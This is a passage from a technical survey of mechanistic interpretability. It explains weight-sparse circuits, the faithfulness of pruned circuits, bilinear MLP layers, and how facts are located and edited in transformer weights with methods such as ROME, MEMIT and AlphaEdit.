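To find the circuit for a task, the team gives every node an on-off switch. A node is a neuron, a channel in an attention head, or a place where a layer reads or writes one entry of the residual stream. Switching a node off freezes it at its average activation. An optimiser then looks for the smallest set of nodes that still does the task with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. The edges of the circuit are the non-zero weights between the remaining nodes.

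Gao and colleagues did this for 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted code equally well. When a circuit's few nodes were removed from the full model, it did much worse on the task.

### How a model closes a quotation mark

A Python string must close with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. One sparse model chooses the matching closing mark using 12 nodes and 9 edges. Two neurons in its first MLP layer respond to the opening mark. One is positive for either kind of mark, so it detects quotation marks. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so it records the type.

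A later attention head uses the detector as its key and the type as its value. Its query is nearly constant, so it always looks for a quotation mark. Suppose the attention score is 5 at the opening mark and 0 at 20 other tokens. A head shares out its attention in proportion to $e^{\text{score}}$, so the mark gets

$$\frac{e^5}{e^5 + 20} \approx 0.88$$

of the total. If the type neuron is 1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one, the head writes 0.88 or −0.88 at the current position. A positive value raises the score of a closing double mark, and a negative value raises that of a single one.

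The two neurons and the head's two channels have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, including the 9 in this circuit. Gao and colleagues therefore think an analyst could find the circuit from the weights without knowing the task. They are less hopeful about a circuit that determines whether the network closes a list with one bracket or two, because its six main channels have 283 connections.

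The bracket circuit provides the best evidence that these explanations are right. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the text so far, then closes two brackets if the average is high enough. With a threshold of 0.15, two open brackets among 10 tokens average 0.2, so the model closes both. Among 40 tokens they average 0.05, so it closes only one. The team therefore predicted that long nested lists would cause mistakes, and the full model made them, as did dense models of similar ability. An unmatched bracket in a comment also caused the sparse model to close two brackets when one was correct.

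The team chose three circuits to study by hand because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day.

### A circuit the model doesn't use

Pruning can also produce a circuit that does the task differently from the full model. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the work with models trained on simple English stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits for two of three tasks, with a weaker advantage for the third. The circuits looked easy to interpret, but several tests suggested that they misrepresented the models.

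In one test, Drori pruned a model for a nonsense task, in which it had to predict "is" for a male name and "when" for a female name. About 30 nodes were enough for over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for the real task of choosing "he" or "she". Pruning could therefore assemble a behaviour that the model had no reason to learn, though it needed more nodes to do so.

Another test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him". All the sentences used for pruning had one male and one female name, so a circuit could succeed by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. Drori ran the pruning 100 times, and 77 runs produced an accurate enough circuit. Many of those 77 gave the wrong pronoun when both names had the same gender. The full model was right 81% of the time in such cases, so it can't have been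 simply choosing the opposite of the second name's gender.

Individual nodes also changed roles. One node separated questions from statements in the pruned model but not in the original. In another circuit, a head that normally attends to the name spread its attention evenly over the sentence.

These results don't show that OpenAI's circuits are wrong. Drori switched nodes off by setting them to zero, which gave smaller circuits than freezing them at their average values, but accepts that freezing might have been more faithful. With freezing, though, even the circuit for choosing "he" or "she" needed about 100 nodes. Drori also stresses that the problem is the pruning, not sparse training.

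Gao and colleagues had already acknowledged that their circuits fail a stricter test, in which every supposedly irrelevant node can take any value it has on ordinary text. In a comment on Drori's post, a researcher who helped develop parameter decomposition reports similar problems and recommends removing random or deliberately harmful combinations of nodes. This would probably make the circuits larger, as with VPD.

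### Describing one weight at a time

Finding out what a single weight does in the full network doesn't require pruning. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim set one weight to zero, run the model on a large body of text and find the places where its predictions change most. A language model reads those places and writes up to 100 short Python functions, each a guess at when the weight matters. One function returns true only when the current word is "import" or "from".

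To test a function, they restore the weight only where the function is true and measure how much of the damage disappears. They call this share the recovery. They then restore it only where the function is false and call the result the inverse. The score is

$$\min(\text{recovery},\; 1 - \text{inverse}).$$

Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010. If restoring the weight only where the function is true reduces that rise to 0.0002, the recovery is 0.8. If restoring it only where the function is false reduces the rise to 0.0009, the inverse is 0.1. The score is 0.8, which passes the threshold of 0.75. A function also fails if it is true for more than half of the text, since such a broad description would explain little.

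The conference version of the study, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* (ICML 2026), reports that 17–35% of non-zero weights in sparse models passed on new text, compared with 5–9% in dense models. The longer version adds a stricter test, in which a weight's average score on ten further samples of text must reliably clear the threshold:

| Model | New text (%) | Ten further samples (%) |
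|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse code model | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Drori's sparse story model | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Drori's dense story model | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70M, dense | 5.0 | 0.4 |

The stricter figures are a better guide. By those figures, the share of interpretable weights falls by roughly half in the sparse models and nearly to zero in the dense ones. The two story models make the fairest comparison because they have the same design and training text. The absolute figures are much less certain. Using a different language model to write the functions changed them by up to 30 percentage points, although the order of the four models stayed the same.

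Individual weights can reveal more than the neuron they feed. One neuron in the code model responds to numbers. Some of its nine non-zero incoming weights matter for one-digit numbers, and others for two- or three-digit numbers. A neuron in the sparse story model responds to verbs of speech, such as "whispered". Some of its weights raise its activation on those verbs, and others lower it on related verbs, such as "thought" and "believed".

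The functions can only describe the nearby text. They predict when a weight matters but not what it does. One weight helps the code model avoid closing a string too early. The best function that looked only at the current token scored −0.98, because the same quotation mark can open or close a string. A function that could also look back up to eight tokens scored 0.83. Some weights that failed may therefore have a clear role that this kind of function can't express.

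In the dense models, hardly any weight had much effect by itself. The models' low scores show that single weights are a poor unit for explaining them, but don't rule out explanations in terms of neurons or rank-one pieces.

### A layer that is only multiplication

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, remove the nonlinear rule from the MLP layer. Many current language models have gated MLP layers, which use two matrices to read the input and multiply the results entry by entry:

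$$g(x) = (Wx) \odot \sigma(Vx).$$

Here $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry, and $\sigma$ is the nonlinear rule. A bilinear layer leaves out $\sigma$:

$$g(x) = (Wx) \odot (Vx).$$

The layer can still compute more than a single matrix could, because it multiplies the input by itself. If $w$ and $v$ are one neuron's rows in the two matrices, its activation is

$$(w \cdot x)(v \cdot x) = \sum_{i,j} w_i v_j\, x_i x_j .$$

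Each number $w_i v_j$ gives the effect of a pair of inputs on that neuron. Collecting these numbers for every neuron makes a third-order tensor, a table with three indices, one for the output and two for the inputs. This table describes the layer completely. A ReLU layer has no such table, because which neurons are active depends on the input.

To find what drives a particular output, such as the score for the digit 5, we add up the neurons' tables, weighting each by its neuron's effect on that output. The result is a square matrix $Q$. Since $x_i x_j$ equals $x_j x_i$, we can make $Q$ symmetric without changing the output. It then has perpendicular eigenvectors $e_k$ of length one, with real eigenvalues $\lambda_k$, and

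$$\text{output} = x^\top Q x = \sum_k \lambda_k\, (e_k \cdot x)^2 .$$

Take the earlier neuron that detects "hot" and "dog" together. Let $x_1$ be 1 if "hot" is present and $x_2$ be 1 if "dog" is present. A bilinear neuron can compute $x_1 x_2$, which is 1 only if both are. Its symmetric matrix and eigenvalues are

$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & \tfrac12 \\ \tfrac12 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \lambda = \tfrac12,\ -\tfrac12, \qquad x_1x_2 = \tfrac14(x_1+x_2)^2 - \tfrac14(x_1-x_2)^2 .$$

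The zeros on the diagonal show that neither word has an effect alone, and the off-diagonal entries show that the two words together do. In the ReLU version, multiplying the matrices on either side of the ReLU hid this interaction.

The formula holds for every possible input, so an analyst can also use it to bound the effect of the terms they left out. If every omitted eigenvalue has an absolute value of at most 0.01, the omitted terms can't change the output by more than 0.01 times the squared length of $x$.

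### Pen strokes, trouser legs and "not good"

Pearce and colleagues first tried this on small networks that classify images. For handwritten digits, the strongest eigenvectors look like pieces of the digit. For a 5, the first two detect the horizontal stroke at the top in different positions, and the next two detect the lower part. For pictures of clothing, the strongest eigenvectors detect edges, such as the gap between trouser legs. Each digit has 512 eigenvalues, but keeping only a handful per digit preserves almost all of the accuracy. The strongest eigenvectors were also similar across separately trained networks (0.8 to 0.9 on average).

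The eigenvectors can also reveal a fault. In networks trained without added noise, some eigenvectors gave heavy weight to isolated pixels near the edge of the image, which rarely contain ink. The team used this to design a faint border pattern that made the network mistake other digits for a chosen one. They did this from the weights alone, without running the network.

Language models are harder to analyse because their middle layers have no obvious outputs. The team used sparse autoencoders to find meaningful directions before and after a layer, so this part of the method needs data. In a model with 33 million parameters, one output feature responds to words such as "not" and raises the scores of positive words such as "good". The layer's table shows that the feature depends on a negation combined with a context that would otherwise lead to a negative word. Either one alone has almost no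 effect. The feature has one large positive and one large negative eigenvalue, as in the "hot dog" example. The team describes this circuit as cherry-picked.

They also tested many features in models with up to 335 million parameters. For most, two eigenvectors were enough to predict the feature's activation with a correlation above 0.75 on text where the feature was active. But the result depends heavily on the autoencoder. In one layer, training the autoencoder 16 times longer raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, while its reconstruction error hardly changed. The eigenvectors may also mix several meanings because, like the directions in an SVD, they have to be perpendicular.

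### What does a bilinear layer cost?

Using bilinear layers seems to reduce performance only slightly. In a test with models of about 30 million parameters, a popular gated layer called SwiGLU reached the same loss as the bilinear layer with 6% less training. The bilinear layers ran faster, so the difference almost disappeared when training time was equal. Riggs, in *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, trained models with 500 million parameters and found that the bilinear type needed about 4% more data. Given flaws in the comparison, Riggs estimates that the bilinear type could be anywhere from 15% worse to 10% better. *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (2025) gives a less favorable view of plain bilinear layers and proposes a modified rule that should perform better while keeping the weights readable.

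A bigger obstacle is that developers don't use bilinear layers. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) notes that deployed models still have gated layers with a nonlinear rule, and concludes that a bilinear layer requires training from scratch. Pearce and colleagues tested a possible alternative by gradually removing the rule from TinyLlama, an existing model with 1.1 billion parameters. After training on 400 million tokens, its loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy trained on the same text with the rule left in. The drop in quality is modest, but the converted model has different weights, so an explanation of it may not apply to the original.

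Depth is also a problem, because each added bilinear layer can double the number of inputs multiplied together, from two with one layer to 4,096 with 12. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026) makes the attention layers bilinear as well, which lets researchers compare whole transformers through their weights without writing out the full table. But explaining a network is harder than comparing two, and the eigenvectors still describe only one layer at a time.

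### From small readable models to large ordinary ones

Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train as dense models of similar ability. Part of the reason is that an H100, a common AI chip, performs about 989 trillion operations a second on solid blocks of numbers but only about 60 trillion on the circuits that scattered non-zero weights would have to use. The team thinks better software could help, but doesn't expect sparse models of this kind ever to match the most capable dense ones.

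Making a model wider while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed improved both its predictions and its circuits. But the team had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey from November, still describes this as a challenge.

A small sparse model could still help explain a large dense one if the two work in similar ways. To test this, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with simple translators between their activations at each layer. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to close the string with the other mark. A similar test with a different signal had a weaker effect. These results suggest the two models represent quotation marks in related ways, but both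 had only four layers, and the training had pushed them to match.

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, avoided sparse training by replacing each matrix of an ordinary model with the product of two sparse ones. They did this for all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small, then adjusted the remaining values. The resulting model predicted text as well as one trained from scratch with the same number of non-zero weights. The adjustment took less than 1% as much text as that training, not counting the text OpenAI originally used to train GPT-2. About 68% of the weights were zero in both models, a much smaller share than in OpenAI's sparsest models. The method also worked on Qwen3.5-27B, a much larger model, but the team replaced only one of its matrices.

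Readable models are also useful for testing other tools, because researchers know what the tools should find. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories and made its activations sparse instead of its weights. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons, and at most 8 can be active at a time. Descriptions of these neurons were 87% accurate at predicting when they would be active, compared with 61% for descriptions of neurons in a dense model that predicted text equally well.

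The team then checked whether standard tools could recover the directions these neurons write. Both tools found only approximations, with an average similarity of 0.71 for a transcoder's units and 0.47 for a sparse autoencoder's. The team also trained a narrower, dense layer to imitate a sparse one, and each of its neurons mixed about 150 of the original neurons. This is direct evidence that fitting a computation into fewer neurons can cause superposition, though a layer trained to imitate a wider one may have more superposition than a layer trained ordinarily.

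## Where in the weights is a fact stored, and can it be changed there?

Developers don't train ordinary language models to be readable, so anyone who wants to correct a fact in one must first find it. Suppose a model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". The prompt doesn't contain the answer, so the weights must hold it in some form. If researchers could find the right weights, they might be able to update the fact without retraining the model, much as Bushnaq and colleagues changed a small model's emoticons by editing one subcomponent.

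Researchers in this area usually treat a fact as a subject (the Space Needle), a relation (is in the city of) and an object (Seattle).

### MLP layers as memories

MLP layers are the obvious place to look, since they hold about two-thirds of the weights in a typical transformer layer. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed that each neuron works like an entry in a memory. Leaving out biases, the layer's output is

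$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i f(k_i \cdot x)\, v_i ,$$

where $x$ is the input, $f$ is a rule such as ReLU, $k_i$ is neuron $i$'s row in the first matrix (its key), and $v_i$ is its column in the second (its value). If an input activates one neuron at 2 and another at 0.5, the layer adds twice the first value plus half the second.

To find out what the keys respond to, the team sampled 160 of the 65,536 neurons in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. For each neuron, a graduate student examined the 25 pieces of training text that activated it most strongly and looked for patterns that appeared in at least three of them. Every neuron had at least one such pattern. In the lower layers, the texts often ended in the same word, such as "substitutes". In the upper layers, they more often shared a topic, such as television shows. Three texts out of 25 is a lenient threshold, though. The students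 also found an average of 3.6 patterns per neuron, so many of the neurons may have been polysemantic.

The team then multiplied each value by the output embedding to find the word it promoted most, and checked whether that word came next in the text that most activated the neuron. It almost never did in the first ten layers. In later layers it did for up to 3.5% of neurons, compared with 0.0004% for a random word. So keys and values are linked, but few neurons simply match a pattern and promote the next word.

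A typical input also activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's 4,096 neurons. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top word was not the top word of any of its neurons, so that word came from their combined output. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) describes how this could work for facts. A direction for "Michael Jordan", made up of several neurons, could trigger the weights that write "plays basketball". The weights would still store the association, but as a link between two directions rather than in one neuron.

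### Tracing a fact through the layers

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed causal tracing to find which activations matter when a model recalls a fact. It runs the model three times:

1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally, and the researchers save all its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", so that the model usually gets the answer wrong.
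3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but replace one activation with its clean value.

The effect of that activation is

$$P_{\text{restored}}(\text{Seattle}) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(\text{Seattle}).$$

If the noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 90% to 10% and restoring one activation raises it to 60%, that activation has an effect of 50 percentage points.

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 points. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt.

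Meng and colleagues concluded that the middle MLP layers look up facts about a subject while the model processes the last token of the subject's name, and that attention then carries the information to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of these layers could store any fact.

Tracing shows which activations carry the answer, not which weights produced it, so it doesn't directly test where a fact is stored in the weights. The usual test of MLP layers is also imprecise, because it restores several neighbouring layers at once and so identifies only a range of layers. Meng and colleagues therefore tried to rewrite a fact by editing the weights in one of the layers they had found.

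### Rewriting one matrix

Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), changes the second matrix of one MLP layer. It treats the whole matrix as a memory, so a key here is the full list of the layer's neuron activations, not one neuron's row. The update is

$$W_{\text{new}} = W + L\,(C^{-1}k)^\top, \qquad L = \frac{v - Wk}{(C^{-1}k)^\top k} .$$

- $W$ is the original matrix.
- $k$ is the key for the subject. The team puts short random texts before "The Space Needle", records the neuron activations at its last token, and averages them.
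- $v$ is the new value. An optimiser searches for an output that makes the model predict the new object, such as "Paris", while changing its completions of "The Space Needle is a" as little as possible.
- $C$ records which keys are common. It adds up $kk^\top$ over the keys from a sample of Wikipedia text.
- $L$ is the direction the edit writes. Its numerator is the gap between the value we want and the current output, $Wk$. Its denominator is a single number that scales the edit so that $W_{\text{new}}k$ equals $v$ exactly.

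A small example shows what this does to other facts. Let $W$ and $C$ both be the identity matrix, which returns every key unchanged, and let $k = (1,0)$ and $v = (0,1)$. Then $L = (0,1) - (1,0) = (-1,1)$, and

$$W_{\text{new}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The edited key now gives $(0,1)$, as intended. The key $(0,1)$, which is perpendicular to it, still gives $(0,1)$. But the key $(0.6, 0.8)$, which overlaps with the edited one, used to give $(0.6, 0.8)$ and now gives $(0, 1.4)$. If that key stood for a related subject, such as another landmark in Seattle, the edit would disturb facts about it too.

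The matrix $C$ protects common keys from this. Suppose the Wikipedia sample contains $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ once each and $(0.6,0.8)$ ten times. The same edit now moves the output for $(0.6,0.8)$ only to about $(0.52, 0.88)$, but the damage shifts to the rarer key $(0,1)$, whose output moves to about $(0.65, 0.35)$.

To test ROME, the team built CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false facts with rephrased prompts and questions about similar subjects. The next table gives results for GPT-2 XL. The first two columns show how often the new answer was more likely than the old one, and the last shows how often the correct answer for a similar subject was still more likely than the new one:

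| Method | Edited prompt (%) | Rephrased prompts (%) | Similar subjects (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on the changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| Editing "knowledge neurons" | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

ROME was the only method that did well on all three tests. In one example, the team edited the model to change Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine. The edited model wrote that Curie had invented the first vaccine, but it didn't describe the physicist Robert Millikan as a doctor, as models edited with two rival methods did. The tests are fairly lenient, however, because the new answer only has to be more likely than the old one, not the most likely of all words.

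### Tracing does not say where to edit

On average, ROME worked best at layers close to those found by tracing, and Meng and colleagues took this as evidence that they had found where the model stores facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether the layers also match for individual facts. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, which has 28 layers, and used ROME to edit each fact at nine layers. Tracing placed many of the facts outside the layers that editing methods normally change, some in layers 1–3 and others in layers 16–20.

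Editing worked no better at the layers where tracing had located a fact. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, facts with a stronger tracing effect were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. Across all edits, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

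Those figures partly reflect how well ROME worked at every layer except the last. Its average score at those layers was above 96%, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also used other editing methods and other tasks, where results varied more. They tried erasing facts, strengthening them, and making the model give the right answer despite a corrupted subject. Tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation. The results also held for GPT-2 XL, for a second dataset, and when the team scored edits on rephrased prompts.

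Tracing gave almost no guidance on which weights to change to erase a fact. This failure is especially important because someone might want to remove dangerous knowledge from a model.

Hase and colleagues don't dismiss tracing, which correctly indicated that edits should target the last token of the subject. They think tracing shows which activations carry the fact, while editing shows where a change would alter the answer. Information builds up over many layers, so an edit in one layer may override what others contribute. That fits Meng and colleagues' conjecture that any middle layer could store a fact, but it makes a successful edit weaker evidence that the edited layer stored the original fact.

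In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) reached a similar conclusion about attention heads. Earlier researchers had chosen 16 of a model's 1,024 heads because their activations best separated true answers from false ones. Adding a simple correction to those heads made the model more truthful, while correcting random heads often had no noticeable effect. When Wang and Veitch used training to find the best possible edit for each set, random heads worked as well as the chosen ones, and about as well as fine-tuning all the heads. Five of 24 single heads picked at random were enough on their own.

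The experiment concerned truthfulness, a broad tendency that may behave differently from a single fact, but it shows that an edit can succeed in a place with no special connection to the behaviour. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024), which applies ROME to a model that isn't a transformer, notes that any linear map can serve as a memory of keys and values. ROME can therefore write a fact into a matrix whether or not training used that matrix to store facts.

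*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) defends localisation against Hase and colleagues, arguing that the result depends on how researchers look for a fact. Methods that search for parts with a strong direct effect on the answer tend to find those that extract the fact and format it. After an edit to those parts, the model may still give the old answer when the question is in a different format, and a little retraining can bring the old knowledge back. Edits to the parts that supply the fact were more robust. The argument is a good reply because Hase and colleagues mostly measured whether an edit worked on short factual prompts, not whether the old knowledge could return. It supports careful analysis of the mechanism, but it doesn't justify using causal tracing to choose where to edit.

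### Facts that ought to follow

A successful edit may leave related statements unchanged. A model edited to say that the Space Needle is in Paris should also say that it is in France, but ROME changes the output for one subject and does nothing specific to update such consequences. It also works in only one direction. Meng and colleagues found that the model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits.

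Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, tested implied facts along with three other requirements. They had the models write full answers and used another language model to judge them, instead of comparing the probabilities of two answers. The table shows their results for a version of Llama trained to reason step by step. AlphaEdit is a newer method designed to avoid changing the outputs for existing knowledge. SCR stores new facts as text and adds the relevant ones to the prompt, leaving the weights unchanged.

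| Method | Edited fact | Rephrased question | Unrelated facts | Implied facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 3.0 | 3.0 | 15.5 | 4.4 |
| ROME, one edit at a time | 36.0 | 42.0 | 3.0 | 18.0 |
| ROME, all edits in sequence | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| AlphaEdit, one edit at a time | 43.0 | 24.0 | 13.5 | 8.9 |
| AlphaEdit, all edits in sequence | 46.0 | 35.0 | 8.0 | 7.6 |
| SCR, one edit at a time | 85.0 | 84.0 | 15.5 | 41.9 |
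| SCR, all edits in sequence | 90.0 | 90.0 | 15.5 | 45.3 |

Even a single ROME edit succeeded only 36% of the time, far below the nearly perfect scores in the original tests. AlphaEdit cut the model's score on unrelated facts by about half, from an already low 15.5 to 8.0. On implied facts, AlphaEdit scored hardly better than the unedited model.

Step-by-step reasoning seems to make the problem worse. Ren and colleagues found cases in which an edited model was about to give the new answer but returned to the old one as it reasoned. Other models did better on the edited facts. On Llama-3.1-8B, AlphaEdit scored 69.5 on these after the full sequence, but only 8.6 on implied facts.

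SCR did better than every method that changed the weights. Searching the stored text and reading a longer prompt slow down each answer, while an edited model runs as fast as before. But for someone who just wants an up-to-date model, retrieval currently looks like the better choice.

### From one edit to ten thousand

A single edit can ruin a model. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) describes three ROME edits. Two of them, which changed the capital of Germany to Paris and placed Sri Lanka south of Australia, did no obvious harm. The third, which placed China in Antarctica, raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, about fifty-fold. Such failures occur when the subject is a single token at the start of the prompt. If the denominator in the formula for $L$ is close to zero, the update becomes enormous. For the China edit, both the denominator and the size of the update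 were outside their normal ranges by a factor of about 1,000.

More often, the damage builds up. Return to the small example, in which an edit changed the output for $(0.6,0.8)$ to $(0,1.4)$. Suppose we repair this with a second edit that restores $(0.6,0.8)$, again with $C$ as the identity. The repair works, but the output for $(1,0)$ moves from $(0,1)$ to $(0.36,0.64)$, which undoes about a third of the first edit. Solving for both facts at once avoids the problem:

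$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.36 & 0.48 \\ 0.64 & 0.52 \end{pmatrix} \text{ after two separate edits}, \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.75 \\ 1 & 0.25 \end{pmatrix} \text{ after solving for both together}.$$

The second matrix gives the right output for both keys, though it changes the output for $(0,1)$.

MEMIT, the successor to ROME by the same group, solves for many facts together and spreads the changes over several layers. It looks for the change $\Delta$ to the original matrix $W_0$ that minimises

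$$\lambda_1 \lVert (W_0+\Delta)K - V \rVert^2 + \lambda_2 \lVert (W_0+\Delta)K_0 - V_0 \rVert^2 .$$

$K$ and $V$ contain the new keys and values, and $K_0$ and $V_0$ contain existing ones to preserve. The double bars mean the sum of the squared errors. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how this formula connects the main methods. When $\lambda_1$ goes to infinity, the new facts must fit exactly, as in ROME. When $\lambda_2$ goes to infinity, the outputs for the preserved keys can't change, as in AlphaEdit.

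In tests on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, MEMIT and AlphaEdit both failed after about 2,000 edits made one after another. The models lost the edited facts and became much worse at judging whether a sentence was positive or negative. The model still worked after 10,000 edits when they were all solved for together.

Liu and colleagues also proved limits on how large the weights can become. The limit grows in proportion to the number of edits for methods that ignore earlier edits, but only logarithmically for methods that take earlier keys into account. With logarithmic growth, the part due to editing is about a third larger after 10,000 edits than after 1,000. The limit doesn't grow when the method solves for all the edits together. These are worst cases, and AlphaEdit collapsed early despite its slow-growing limit, so the size of the weights probably doesn't fully explain the collapse.

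Ren and colleagues suggest another. A model's activations vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others. If they normally vary by 0.01 along one direction, a shift of 0.05 from an edit is tiny in absolute terms but five times the normal variation. In their tests, larger relative shifts were associated with worse performance for ROME and MEMIT, but not clearly for AlphaEdit. They present the theory as a hypothesis for others to test.

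Liu and colleagues propose a way to make edits one at a time and get the same matrix as solving for them all together. Their method keeps a running total of the keys instead of storing every past edit, although rounding errors can accumulate. This addresses one cause of collapse, but the results can't be better than those of a single joint edit, so it doesn't by itself solve the problem of implied facts.

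### Neurons, layers or attention heads?

If a successful edit doesn't show where a model stores a fact, researchers need other evidence to locate it. They have proposed that a fact is stored in a few neurons, in a narrow range of MLP layers, across many layers, or partly in attention heads that assemble the answer during recall.

The evidence that single neurons store facts is weak. If a few neurons held each fact, changing them should change the answer, but in Meng and colleagues' tests, editing "knowledge neurons" raised success on the edited prompt only from 22.2% to 28.7%. A better edit to the same neurons might have worked, so this result isn't decisive. The finding that a layer's top word usually comes from a combination of neurons is stronger evidence against this kind of storage, because it doesn't depend on an edit. Small groups of neurons can still carry out recognisable steps,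 as in the earlier example, which went from a city to its state and then to the state's capital.

The evidence that MLP layers supply facts is much better. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) examined which words the residual stream promotes at the last token of a subject. For "Iron Man", these included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". In the upper layers of GPT-2 XL, nearly half of the top 50 words were related to the subject. Switching off ten consecutive early MLP layers cut the share of related words by about 88%, while switching off attention in the same layers cut it by less than 30%.

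These related words appear before the model has selected an answer. To find out how it selects one, the team blocked the last position in the prompt from attending to earlier ones. Blocking attention to the relation, such as "is owned by", reduced the probability of the answer by 35–45%. Blocking attention to the subject in somewhat later layers reduced it by up to 60%. The model therefore seems to collect many facts about the subject, pass the relation to the end of the prompt, and then use attention to pick out the requested fact.

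In 68% of cases, the model's final answer was the top word in the output of at least one attention layer, but it ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector. Attention therefore does more than copy an answer that is already prominent. Geva and colleagues also multiplied out the heads' value-output tables, using the method described earlier for reading words from weights. For 30% of these events in GPT-2 XL and 39% in GPT-J, a head's table linked a token of the subject directly to the answer, so some facts seem to be stored partly in the attention weights. These percentages are approximate because the tables are exact only for small models without MLP layers.

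In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) tested whether recall depends on a single layer. They used 2,000 facts in each of two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. For a prompt such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they passed the vectors for "Angela Merkel" through only some of the layers. In the skipped layers, they used vectors from a run about a different person, such as Bill Gates. They then looked for a set of layers that still gave "German" but would stop doing so if they removed any layer from it.

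Most facts needed several layers. The average, counting the embedding, was 5.9 in Llama and 8.0 in Qwen. At least one layer was skipped in 79% of Qwen's sets of layers and 33% of Llama's. For more than 80% of facts in both models, the team also found a different set that worked, usually larger and deeper in the network.

This is strong evidence that no single layer holds a whole fact, but it doesn't show that every layer in a set stores part of the fact. Some layers may only convert the vector into a form that the next layer can use. Hochman and colleagues also don't know whether the models use the alternative sets in ordinary operation. Those sets moved deeper when the team stopped feeding in vectors from another person. If several layers are necessary, an edit could work at any of them, which would help explain why tracing is a poor guide to editing.

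A transformer can keep its facts in one replaceable part. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025) describes small transformers with an MLP layer that stores who wrote which book. Replacing that layer with one that stored different authors raised the loss on words other than the author names by only about 3%. This doesn't show that ordinary language models have a separate store for facts, because these models were designed to have one.

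Some facts change over time, such as who is a country's president, so the model has to use the year to choose between several answers for the same subject and relation. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) found that four open-weight models do this by two routes. In one, the year changes the vector at the subject's last token, and attention heads extract the answer from it. In the other, information about the year goes directly to the last position in the prompt, where MLP layers favour the right answer. The models used both routes for most questions, and the routes' effects added up. An edit that changes only what the model stores at the subject could therefore leave the other route favouring the old answer.

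## How much can the weights hold, and is memorised text kept apart from skill?

Recalling one fact usually takes several layers, and the same weights serve many facts. Researchers can still measure how many bits a whole network has stored, even when they can't say where. Picking one of two equally likely options takes one bit, picking one of eight takes three, and picking one of 200 takes $\log_2 200$, or about 7.6.

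### Two bits of fact per parameter

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented up to 20 million people and trained language models on their biographies. They picked each person's details at random, so they knew exactly how much information the data contained. There were 67,200 possible birth dates, 200 birth cities, 300 universities, 100 majors and 263 employers. Including one bit for the pronoun, each person's details come to about 48 bits, and the name adds some more.

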